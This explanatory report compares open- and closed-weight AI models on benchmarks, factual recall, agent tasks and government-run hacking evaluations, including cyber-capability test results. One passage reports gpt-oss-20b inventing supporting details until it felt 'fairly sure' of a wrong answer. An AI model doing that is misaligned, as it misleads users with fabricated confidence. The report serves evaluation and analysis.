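Developers find it harder to train for a test when its problems are secret. In a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, the best open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

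That difference may somewhat overstate the real gap. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep the test questions secret, and a faulty set-up there can lower the scores. Some developers of closed models have also had access to parts of the supposedly private tests, which could raise their models' scores. But Epoch AI also notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, probably because their developers work harder on public ones.

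The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the same pattern in a single model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model from April 2026. By DeepSeek's own results, it was about as capable as closed models released two months earlier, but CAISI (2026) found it most similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI used nine benchmarks across five fields and committed to the whole set in advance, so it could not pick tests after seeing the results. Two of the nine were not public. One of them, PortBench, asks a model to rewrite command-line programs in another programming language. The gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models it had appeared to match, varied greatly by test:

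| Benchmark | Public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (visual puzzles) | No | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (programming) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |

CAISI used a formula like the ECI's to combine its results, applying it to individual tasks. On its scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 has about a 75% chance and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

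Secrecy may not be the only reason the gap is wider on the two private benchmarks. They also test different skills from the exam-style public ones, and models that score near 100% on a mathematics test have little room to show a difference. The comparison is good evidence that DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks understated the gap, but it is not enough to separate the effect of training for the test from real differences in skill.

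The lag also depends on the open model. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, when GPT-5.2 was six months old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the two models similar overall. Cloutier and colleagues also found a six-month lag for this pair, using a different set of tests.

CAISI's estimates come from comparing Chinese models with US ones, not open models with closed ones. The two comparisons overlap because most leading open models are Chinese. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have been an average of 7 months behind US models since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

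#### Gaps that have not closed yet

The lag between release dates can be measured only once an open model has matched a closed model's score. Average lags therefore leave out scores that no open model has matched yet, and the lags for those scores may turn out to be the longest.

WeirdML is a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model has to study a dataset and write a program that learns from it. The model gets five tries per run, and its best result counts. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, written in about August 2025, reports that no open model had matched o1-preview's advance on WeirdML eleven months after o1-preview's release. Neither DeepSeek-R1 nor the improved R1 of May 2025 had done so, and several other Chinese models had only roughly matched DeepSeek.

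Cloutier and colleagues tested the same improved R1 on benchmarks typical of the first reasoning models, including AIME, and concluded that it had closed the gap to o1 in 8.5 months. Both results can be right, because an open model may catch up on the kinds of problems its developers trained it for and stay behind on unusual ones. However, WeirdML is a single benchmark with few tasks, and its creators call their conclusions tentative.

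Cloutier and colleagues also argue that open models catch up faster each time, but the evidence doesn't settle whether the lag is shrinking. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first major closed model of each. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1, while in the era of AI agents, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. The trend rests on only three points, and the choice of starting model for each era is a matter of judgement. For example, GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their tests, and open models took six months to pass it. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found the opposite trend, in which the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and has grown since.

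### How open models keep up

Companies that publish their models' weights are only months behind the leading closed companies, though they usually have much less computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computation as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

Once one company shows that a method works, others know it is worth trying to copy. Several companies released reasoning models within months of o1, some using several times less training computation. Similarly, in biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

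Developers who know the method still lag behind, because a new training run may take three months and the frontier advances in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu AI spent much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so they evidently could not just copy a finished recipe. Closed companies can also learn from open models, and more easily than the reverse, because developers of open models often publish the details.

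Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Epoch considers distillation the most convincing of the explanations, perhaps reducing the computation needed severalfold. That would offset only part of a tenfold disadvantage in computation.

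The reduction in pretraining compute is much larger in some subjects than in others. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into the Qwen models, the distilled models needed at least hundreds of times less pretraining compute to reach their MATH scores, but only several times less to reach their GPQA Diamond scores.

Experts disagree about how much distillation contributed to particular models. The newsletter Interconnects argues that it played at most a relatively small part in Kimi K3, and credits Moonshot AI's own work on data, algorithms and training environments. Outsiders can't check this, because the company has not published its training data.

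Researchers carry knowledge with them when they change jobs, and skilled teams with little computing power have a strong reason to find methods that need less of it, such as DeepSeek's GRPO. But researchers move in both directions, and richer companies pay more. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher typically earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. It doubts that talent gives companies with less computing power an advantage.

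Developers of small models can also distill large open models. This added no delay in DeepSeek's case, because it released its 32B student together with R1. Better graphics cards help too, by raising the size limit for what counts as small. Epoch AI set that limit at 28 billion parameters for Nvidia's RTX 4090 and 40 billion for its successor, the RTX 5090. QwQ-32B would have been too large under the earlier limit.

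### Models that companies have not released

All these lags are measured from the day a closed model was released to the public. The company had usually finished training it well before then. GPT-4 was ready 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues.

In a more recent case, Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, as scaling01 notes, but the company didn't announce it until 7 April. In June, the public got Claude Fable 5, probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Fable 5 came out 114 days after Mythos finished training. Amazon Ergo matched Fable 5's score 175 days after Fable 5's release or, by that estimate, about 290 days after Mythos finished training.

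The lag is also longer when measured forward from such a model than when measured back from an open one. In July 2026, Kimi K3 was about five months behind the public frontier on the ECI. scaling01 projected from the trend at that time that Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's estimated level in March 2027, eleven months after Mythos Preview was announced.

Open developers also hold back finished models, though sometimes only briefly. Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October 2026, twelve days before it published the weights. Measuring the lag between the dates when training ended would therefore lengthen it by less than the closed companies' delays alone suggest. But no one outside Moonshot AI could download the model during those twelve days, so every published lag still underestimates the time between a leading company having a capability and anyone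 being able to download it.

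## Comparisons across subjects: mathematics against knowledge and long tasks

VibeThinker-3B scores 94.3 on AIME 2026, ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 91.7. On GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science, VibeThinker-3B scores 70.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scores 91.9, a difference of 43 questions out of 198. VibeThinker-3B is also about six questions short of the 73.3 that OpenAI reported for o1-preview 21 months earlier.

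Of the five mathematics tests that Xu and colleagues list, the small model compares best with Gemini 3 Pro on AIME 2026. Gemini 3 Pro leads on the other four by 4.5 to 8.2 points, but the gap in science is more than twice as wide as the widest gap in mathematics.

s1-32B showed the same split. Its training and forced thinking added 30 points on AIME 2024, but Muennighoff and colleagues report a gain of 10.6 points on GPQA Diamond, from 49.0 to 59.6, still far below o1-preview's score.

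### Procedures compress, facts may not

Xu and colleagues explain the split with their Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis, according to which some abilities fit into few parameters and others need many. Solving a mathematics problem means searching for a route to the answer, respecting constraints, noticing errors and combining steps, and a model can reuse these procedures on almost any problem. Facts have no such common core, so a model needs more parameters to know more of them.

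A child who learns long multiplication can work out all 8,100 products of two two-digit numbers, and the three-digit ones too. No such method exists for birthdays, which have to be memorized one by one. Picking out one day in a century takes log₂(36,525) ≈ 15 bits of information, so a million unrelated birthdays take about 15 million bits, and learning the first half million doesn't reduce the number of bits needed for the rest.

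If the hypothesis is right, small models should be able to match large ones in mathematics but trail them in science. The table that Xu and colleagues compiled partly bears this out:

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 3B | 41.0 | 41.7 |
| VibeThinker-3B | 3B | 94.3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4B | 84.0 | 76.2 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12B | 77.5 | 78.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20B | 90.2 | 71.5 |
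| Nemotron-3-Nano | 30B | 90.1 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671B | 94.2 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397B | 91.3 | 88.4 |

The large models lead in science. But Qwen3.5-4B, with only a billion more parameters than VibeThinker-3B, answers 12 more questions correctly and beats two models five and seven times its size. Google's Gemma 4 12B scores slightly above the 77.3 that OpenAI reported for o1. SmolLM3 is the same size as VibeThinker-3B but scores 28 points lower. Training evidently has a large effect on GPQA scores at a fixed size.

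VibeThinker-3B's weak result may have more to do with its base model than with its size. The base model specialises in programming and may have been trained on less science text than a general model. Xu and colleagues didn't put a general 3B model through the same training, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

The hypothesis also does not easily explain the gap on OJBench, a set of competition programming problems that require little knowledge of the world. VibeThinker-3B scores 38.6 and Gemini 3 Pro scores 58.8, a difference almost as large as the one on GPQA Diamond. Apparently 3 billion parameters could not hold some of the skill needed for harder programming problems, or at least this training did not produce it.

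### Recall of particular facts

GPQA Diamond is a poor test of the hypothesis because it mixes knowledge with reasoning. A model that doesn't remember a result may still derive it or rule out three of the four options. AA-Omniscience, a test from Artificial Analysis, uses direct questions about facts.

Two open models from Thinking Machines show that a smaller model can match a larger one on GPQA Diamond while answering fewer factual questions correctly. Inkling Small has 276 billion parameters, less than a third as many as Inkling. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model* reports that Inkling Small scores higher on GPQA Diamond, 89% to 87%. On AA-Omniscience, however, it answers 31% of questions correctly, against Inkling's 40%, which Artificial Analysis (2026) calls typical of models with fewer parameters. Neither model fits on a consumer graphics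 card.

The pattern also holds for smaller models. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) gives Qwen3.5 27B a GPQA score of 86%, close to the 88.4% that Xu and colleagues list for the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. But on AA-Omniscience the 27B model scores −42, compared with −30 for the larger one. GPT-5 at medium effort scores −10, although the 27B model matched it on the overall Intelligence Index.

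The overall AA-Omniscience score can be negative because it is roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Inkling, for instance, answered 40% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 63% of the rest, or 38% of the total, for a score of 2. A model that refused every question would score 0, which is higher than GPT-5's score.

A better score can therefore come from knowing more or from guessing less. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis reported −2 for the 15-billion-parameter MiniCPM5-15B and −6 for Qwen3.8 27B. The smaller model may well know fewer facts and decline to answer more often. The percentage of right answers is a better measure of what a model knows, and in the Inkling pair the larger model's is clearly higher.

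### Thinking longer about a fact

Long reasoning made up for small size in mathematics. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested whether it also helps with factual questions, using 14 reasoning models, six of them small open ones. The models answered questions from SimpleQA, FACTS Parametric and FRAMES without a search engine or other outside source. The FRAMES questions require combining several facts.

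The researchers varied the thinking time in whatever way each model allowed:

- OpenAI's models, including the open gpt-oss-20b, and xAI's Grok-3 mini have a setting for reasoning effort.
- Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 accept a budget of thinking tokens.
- For DeepSeek's distilled models and two Qwen3 models, the team lengthened the thinking by budget forcing.

The researchers told most models to answer only if they were sure and otherwise to say they didn't know. A second model marked each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The researchers checked 300 of these marks by hand and disagreed with two.

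More reasoning hardly changed accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy stayed almost the same on all three sets. gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort and nothing more at high effort. Gemini 2.5 improved by over 6 points on SimpleQA when its reasoning budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but mainly because the smallest budgets had cut its reasoning off.

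False answers often became more common at higher reasoning effort. On SimpleQA, the share of questions answered wrongly rose between low and high effort by 25 percentage points for gpt-oss-20b and 9 points for GPT-5. Of gpt-oss-20b's new errors, 95% were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort.

By contrast, DeepSeek's distilled 14B model gave fewer false answers on SimpleQA, by over 12 points. In 89% of the cases where a false answer disappeared, the model had switched to answering "I don't know", so the drop did not come from better recall of facts.

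Zhao and colleagues looked at gpt-oss-20b's reasoning to see where its confidence came from. In one case the model guessed that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details until it was "fairly sure", and the date was wrong. When the model got a SimpleQA question wrong, its final answer first appeared on average 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17% at high effort. At high effort it therefore spent a much larger share of its text going back over a guess it had already made. The guess didn't necessarily come sooner, because the high-effort reasoning had over eight times as many tokens.

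There is a theoretical reason to expect little from extra thinking here. Take a fact that follows from no general pattern, such as a stranger's birthday. Call the correct answer A, the trained model M and whatever the model finally writes Y. The model's text can depend on A only through what training put into M, and information theory then guarantees that

I(A; Y) ≤ I(A; M)

where I measures how much one thing tells us about another. However long the model thinks, its answer can't contain more information about the birthday than the model already did.

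The inequality sets an upper limit, and a model may be well below it, so thinking can still help the model recall something it has stored. Zhao and colleagues note that some thinking can be better than none. Thinking can also help a model work out facts that follow from other facts, but it can't supply isolated facts that a small model never learned.

### Does mathematics training carry over?

Training a model only on mathematics might improve or worsen its performance in other subjects. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, using a single set of mathematics questions and Qwen3-14B-Base, a base model with 14 billion parameters.

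They trained one copy on solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B, keeping only those with correct final answers. Another copy learned by reinforcement learning with GRPO. The results, in percent, were:

| Test | Base model | After copying | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
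| HeadQA (medical questions) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting made-up claims) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Both copies gained at least 13 points on GPQA Diamond without any science training, so part of that test measures reasoning that carries over from mathematics. Their HeadQA scores hardly changed. This fits the idea that mathematics training helps a model with the parts of a science question it can work out, but doesn't teach it medical facts.

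In the other rows, reinforcement learning improved coding by 11 points and left instruction-following intact, while copying made both worse. Huan and colleagues conclude that copying makes models forget general abilities.

"Forget" may be too strong for some of these results. HaluEval questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would be right about half the time. A score of 2.3 suggests that the copy rarely answered in a form the grader accepted. On ACPBench, a planning test, both copies' scores rose from 10.7 to more than 65, and much of that gain could come from learning to give a usable answer. The study's summary index averages relative gains, so ACPBench dominates it, and the individual test scores are more informative.

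Huan and colleagues tested whether gains in mathematics carried over to other subjects, while Hochlehnert and colleagues tested whether they carried over to newer mathematics exams. A method could do well on one test and badly on the other, so the study does not necessarily contradict Hochlehnert and colleagues' finding in their re-tests that reinforcement learning overfitted to AIME 2024 and that copying generalised better.

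Copying may be more damaging because it pulls the model towards another model's way of writing, whereas reinforcement learning mostly changes how often the model does things it already did. Huan and colleagues found that the copying model's next-token probabilities had moved much further from the base model's than those of the model trained with reinforcement learning. A second measure, of changes in the model's internal activity, is less convincing because the two models differed clearly on mathematics (19.2 against 8.5) but hardly at all on the non-reasoning tests (38.2 against 36.9), where their scores were furthest apart.

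Developers can limit the damage by training on a broader mix of data. DeepSeek included ordinary chatbot examples in training its distilled models, and VibeThinker-3B, whose training ended with instruction following, scores 93.4 on IFEval. The harm that Huan and colleagues measured is therefore a risk of distilling only mathematics.

### Software and agent tasks

A mathematics competition problem fits on a few lines and requires one answer. In an agent task, the model uses tools such as a command line and chooses each action based on the results of earlier ones, sometimes over hundreds of steps.

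Small mistakes matter more over a long task. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and can't repair its mistakes, it has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 steps. At 97% per step, the chance is 5%. Real agents notice and fix some errors, so this exaggerates the effect, but two models that perform similarly on short problems can still perform very differently on long ones.

Small open models did surprisingly well on such tasks in early 2026. According to Artificial Analysis, Qwen3.5 27B scored 55 on a group of agent tests in April, ahead of GPT-5 at medium effort with 46. Gemma 4 31B solved 36% of the tasks in TerminalBench Hard, a command-line test, while GPT-5 at low effort solved 27%. GPT-5 was eight months old by then, and these models remained far behind it in factual recall.

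Mathematics scores were a poor guide to which small models could do this. The Decoder's *Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6 leads Google's Gemma 4 across agentic coding benchmarks* compares two models that are close in mathematics and science:

| Test | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 92.7 | 89.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 86.0 | 84.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 51.5 | 42.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.4 | 52.0 |

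SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in existing software projects. In the same comparison, Alibaba Cloud lists a score of only 17.4 for Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a slightly smaller model from the same Google family. Alibaba had an interest in making its own model look good, and agent scores depend heavily on how the tester connects the model to its tools, but differences this large are hard to explain by the set-up alone.

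Epoch AI tested Alibaba's hosted version of the earlier Qwen3.5-35B-A3B across a wider range of tasks. The right-hand column gives the best result of any model, including ones that came out months later:

| Test | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, hosted | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 84% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond | 82% | 97% |
| Mystery Game Puzzles | 20% | 95% |
| Vending-Bench 2 | $463 | $16,843 |

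In Vending-Bench 2 the model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, and its score is the money it has at the end. The best model finished with 36 times as much money as this one, while an older open model from Alibaba did even worse than this one, ending at −$11.

#### The same model at 52 and at 20

How far small models trail on long tasks also depends on task difficulty. In August 2026, Willison (2026) called Qwen 3.8 27B "truly astonishing" in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. The model matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and scored one point below two open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters.

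Artificial Analysis then replaced the tests in its index. Its *Qwen3.8 27B* now lists the model at 20, and its *GPT-6 Astra* lists the OpenAI model, released in September, at 57. The two scores may come from slightly different versions of the new index, but that can't account for a 37-point gap.

Five agent tests, covering office work, software and scientific research, make up 60% of the total in the new version of the *AA Intelligence Index* (Raschka, 2026). Agent tests and short coding tasks already made up about as much of an earlier version, so a new emphasis on agents explains little of the drop. The main difference is that the new tests are harder. On the old ones, Qwen3.8 27B scored close to much larger models although it was less capable.

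Reasoning still helps Qwen3.8 27B, which scores 10 with reasoning switched off and 20 at its highest setting. But GPT-6 Astra scores 43 at its lowest setting and takes about 3 minutes per task, compared with 29 minutes for Qwen3.8 27B at its highest. Newer small models haven't narrowed the gap much. Artificial Analysis' *소형 오픈 웨이트 AI 모델 비교(4B~40B)*, a Korean-language ranking of small open models, places Qwen4 35B A3B and Inkling 2 Mini at the top on the company's Progress Index. Inkling 2 Mini also scores 20 on the Intelligence Index.

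### Looking facts up

A small model with a search engine doesn't need to store facts such as birthdays. The limit that Zhao and colleagues derived no longer applies, because web pages supply information that the model never had. When gpt-oss-20b was trying to date the researcher's honour, it wrote "We can check his CV", but it couldn't do so without a browser.

Search should therefore remove much of a small model's disadvantage on isolated facts, because reading a date off a page takes far less capacity than remembering it. This only works if the model searches when it needs to, and gpt-oss-20b became more likely to answer from memory the longer it reasoned. A developer could avoid this problem by making the model search before every answer.

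Search probably helps less with questions like those in GPQA Diamond. A chemistry problem may describe a reaction without naming it, and someone who doesn't recognise the reaction won't know what to search for. Long pages also take up memory, so a model on a home computer can hold only a few in its context at once.

Multi-step search is also an agent task, and small models vary widely in their ability to do such tasks. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which can find and fix bugs in a large software project, can probably manage a literature search. There is less reason to expect this of VibeThinker-3B, since none of the ten benchmarks Xu and colleagues list for it tests tool use.

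These arguments rely on related results. A direct test would give a small and a large model the same questions, first from memory and then with the same search engine, and measure how much the gap between their scores shrinks. The recall scores above cover only the from-memory part. Search would also help the large model, so the small model might not catch up even if its score improved a lot.

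## Government and independent tests of hacking ability

Hacking involves long agent tasks, on which small models vary widely, and requires specialist facts that they tend to lack. Government institutes and private testers have measured how far open models trail closed ones at hacking, and most of their estimates put the leading open models four to seven months behind. Those models are all far too large to fit on a consumer graphics card, and there are very few first-hand results for models that do fit.

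### Where hacking resembles mathematics and where it differs

Long reasoning spread quickly in mathematics partly because a program can check the answers, and a program can check the results of much hacking too. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to find a hidden piece of text, so the grader only compares two strings. An exploit, which is code that uses a flaw in a program to make it misbehave, can be checked by running it on a test copy. Developers can therefore let a model practise hacking and reward its successes, as they do with competition problems. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, on cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

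But attacking a whole network is an agent task that requires a long series of actions. It also requires knowledge of particular programs and their past flaws, much of which a model has to memorise.

### The UK institute's study of July 2026

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers short tasks and long attacks separately. The institute tested two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and looked for closed models that performed about as well.

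The short tasks cover skills such as cryptography and finding flaws in software. There are 70 of them, at four levels:

- 18 for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security
- 25 for apprentices with one to three years' experience
- 19 for practitioners with three to ten years
- 8 for experts with more than ten years

Each model had five attempts at every task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the equivalent of nearly 6,000 book pages. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it. In the institute's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

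GLM-5.2 matched the closed models at all four difficulty levels, although eight expert tasks are too few to show much. The evidence for the overall match is stronger, because the open models still matched the same closed ones when AISI raised the token limit to 50 million and used its full set of 96 tasks.

The long test is a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines in four separate sections. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

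GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept up with Opus 4.6 until it stalled at step 11. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even when it was new. DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag behind the frontier on this test must therefore be more than seven months, compared with five on the short tasks.

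The difference between short and long tasks fits the idea that long sequences of actions are a separate difficulty. AISI treats the network result as the weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan.

The test networks are easier than well-defended real ones because nobody is defending them and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated their ability. The software around a model can matter a lot. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites a project called AgentFlow, in which an automated search for better software of this kind contributed much of an open model's performance.

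Open models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The price of one Opus run would cover about 70 DeepSeek runs, though more runs help little if they all stall at the same point.

### CAISI's results and the joint test of Kimi K3

The US government's CAISI reached nearly the same estimate with different tests. It found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which makes the lag four months. It found a longer lag, six months, for GLM-5.2's overall ability.

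The individual scores, in percent, show how much further the closed frontier had moved by then:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. It awards points for 16 stages of progress, so a model can earn points without completing an attack. CTF-Archive is a set of difficult capture-the-flag challenges. GLM-5.2 performs similarly to frontier models on the mathematics and science tests, which leave little room for scores to differ, but it is far behind them in hacking.

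CAISI tested the closed models with their outer safeguards switched off to measure their maximum capability. The public versions would refuse some of these tasks. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of the 10 ExploitBench tasks that CAISI used to check its safeguards.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 followed in July 2026, and UK AISI and CAISI examined it together in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. On the 32-step network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. It completed the whole attack in one run out of ten.

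*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* reports that a closed model completed the same network in 2 of 10 attempts in April. With only ten runs each, Kimi K3's one success can't be distinguished from two, so measured by completed attacks it might be only about three months behind that model. But two closed models had completed the network in 6 and 7 of 10 runs, making them clearly more reliable.

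The ExploitBench results are less favourable. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. (CAISI's own report has 21.4% for GLM-5.2, and the joint assessment doesn't explain the difference.) At the highest level, where an attacker can run any code on the target, the strongest models succeeded on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 succeeded on none. An average score can therefore obscure whether a model completes attacks or only gets partway through them.

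The security company Irregular also found that Kimi K3 improved most on long tasks. In its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GLM-5.2 did best on short technical tasks. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was much more reliable over long sessions. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model scored 0% on Irregular's multi-stage scenarios. Closed models began to solve some of them in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so a few months later.

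### Measuring ability by how long a task takes people

Lyptus Research, a safety research group, measured the lag on a scale of human working time. Its study used 291 tasks, and ten security professionals helped to estimate how long each would take a person. Peters (2025), in *Extending cyber task horizons*, describes an earlier version of the method, borrowed from the research group METR. For each model, a program fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

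P = σ(a(log h − log t))

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this formula, with log h as the model's capability and log t as the task's difficulty. The value h is the model's time horizon. A model with a three-hour horizon solves about half of the tasks that take a professional three hours.

4o4 AI's *Import AI 452* reports that the best closed models of early 2026 had a horizon of 3.2 hours and that GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the horizon of the leading models has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. GLM-5's lag happens to equal one doubling time, so it had half the horizon and could handle tasks of about an hour and a half.

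The horizon depends heavily on how much text the model may write. GPT-5.3-Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with ten million. That increase is log₂(10.5/3.1) ≈ 1.76 doublings, or about ten months of progress at 5.7 months per doubling. If one model makes better use of extra tokens than another, the choice of token budget can therefore matter more than the lag between open and closed models.

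Peters's figures also depend on how the models are tested. In June 2025 the best models had a horizon of 6 minutes, about a thirtieth of the later figure. Five doublings in well under a year would be far faster than either study's trend, so much of the increase must come from changes in the test. For example, the earlier study allowed only one attempt at each task.

### Why the estimates run from four to seven months

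In October 2026, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months, using a version of its capability index made up of hacking tests. Side by side, the estimates are:

| Source | Open model | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Success on short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Success on short tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Progress through the network | Almost 7 months |
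| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Combined score on hacking tests | 4 months |
| Lyptus Research | GLM-5 | Time horizon | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Combined index of hacking tests | 6–7 months |

These figures are more consistent than they seem. Three of the six concern GLM-5.2, and both institutes found a lag of four months when they used mostly short tasks. The lag grows to almost seven months only on the network. Epoch AI and Lyptus Research tested other models with other mixtures of tasks, so their longer lags are not evidence that open models fell further behind during 2026.

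Z.ai's own results suggest a much smaller gap. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it trailed both on ExploitBench. Epoch AI's index is the better guide to overall hacking ability, since Z.ai chose which results to announce.

AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will match the unusually large advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before those advances. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) adds that the lag between release dates is not the same as the time an attacker needs to find a good enough substitute, or the time until attacks do damage.

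One explanation for the gap in exploit development is distillation. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of training Kimi K3 on the output of Anthropic's Fable, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* presents the hacking results as support for this accusation. Distillation would plausibly produce this gap, because public closed models refuse many hacking tasks and so provide few examples to train on. But Kimi K3 would show the same gap if Moonshot AI had given it little practice at writing exploits.

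### What removing attack material did to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, allows a rare comparison between training with and without hacking data. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that the model is Kimi K3 with much more training after the initial phase. Its ability to write exploits kept rising during development. Moonshot AI traced this to security content in the general training data and security exercises among the reinforcement-learning tasks.

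Before publishing the weights, the company removed the security material from both and kept the general coding tasks. The aim was to avoid pushing forward "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with a downloadable model, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results on Moonshot AI's own test of exploiting real flaws:

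| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, released version | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |

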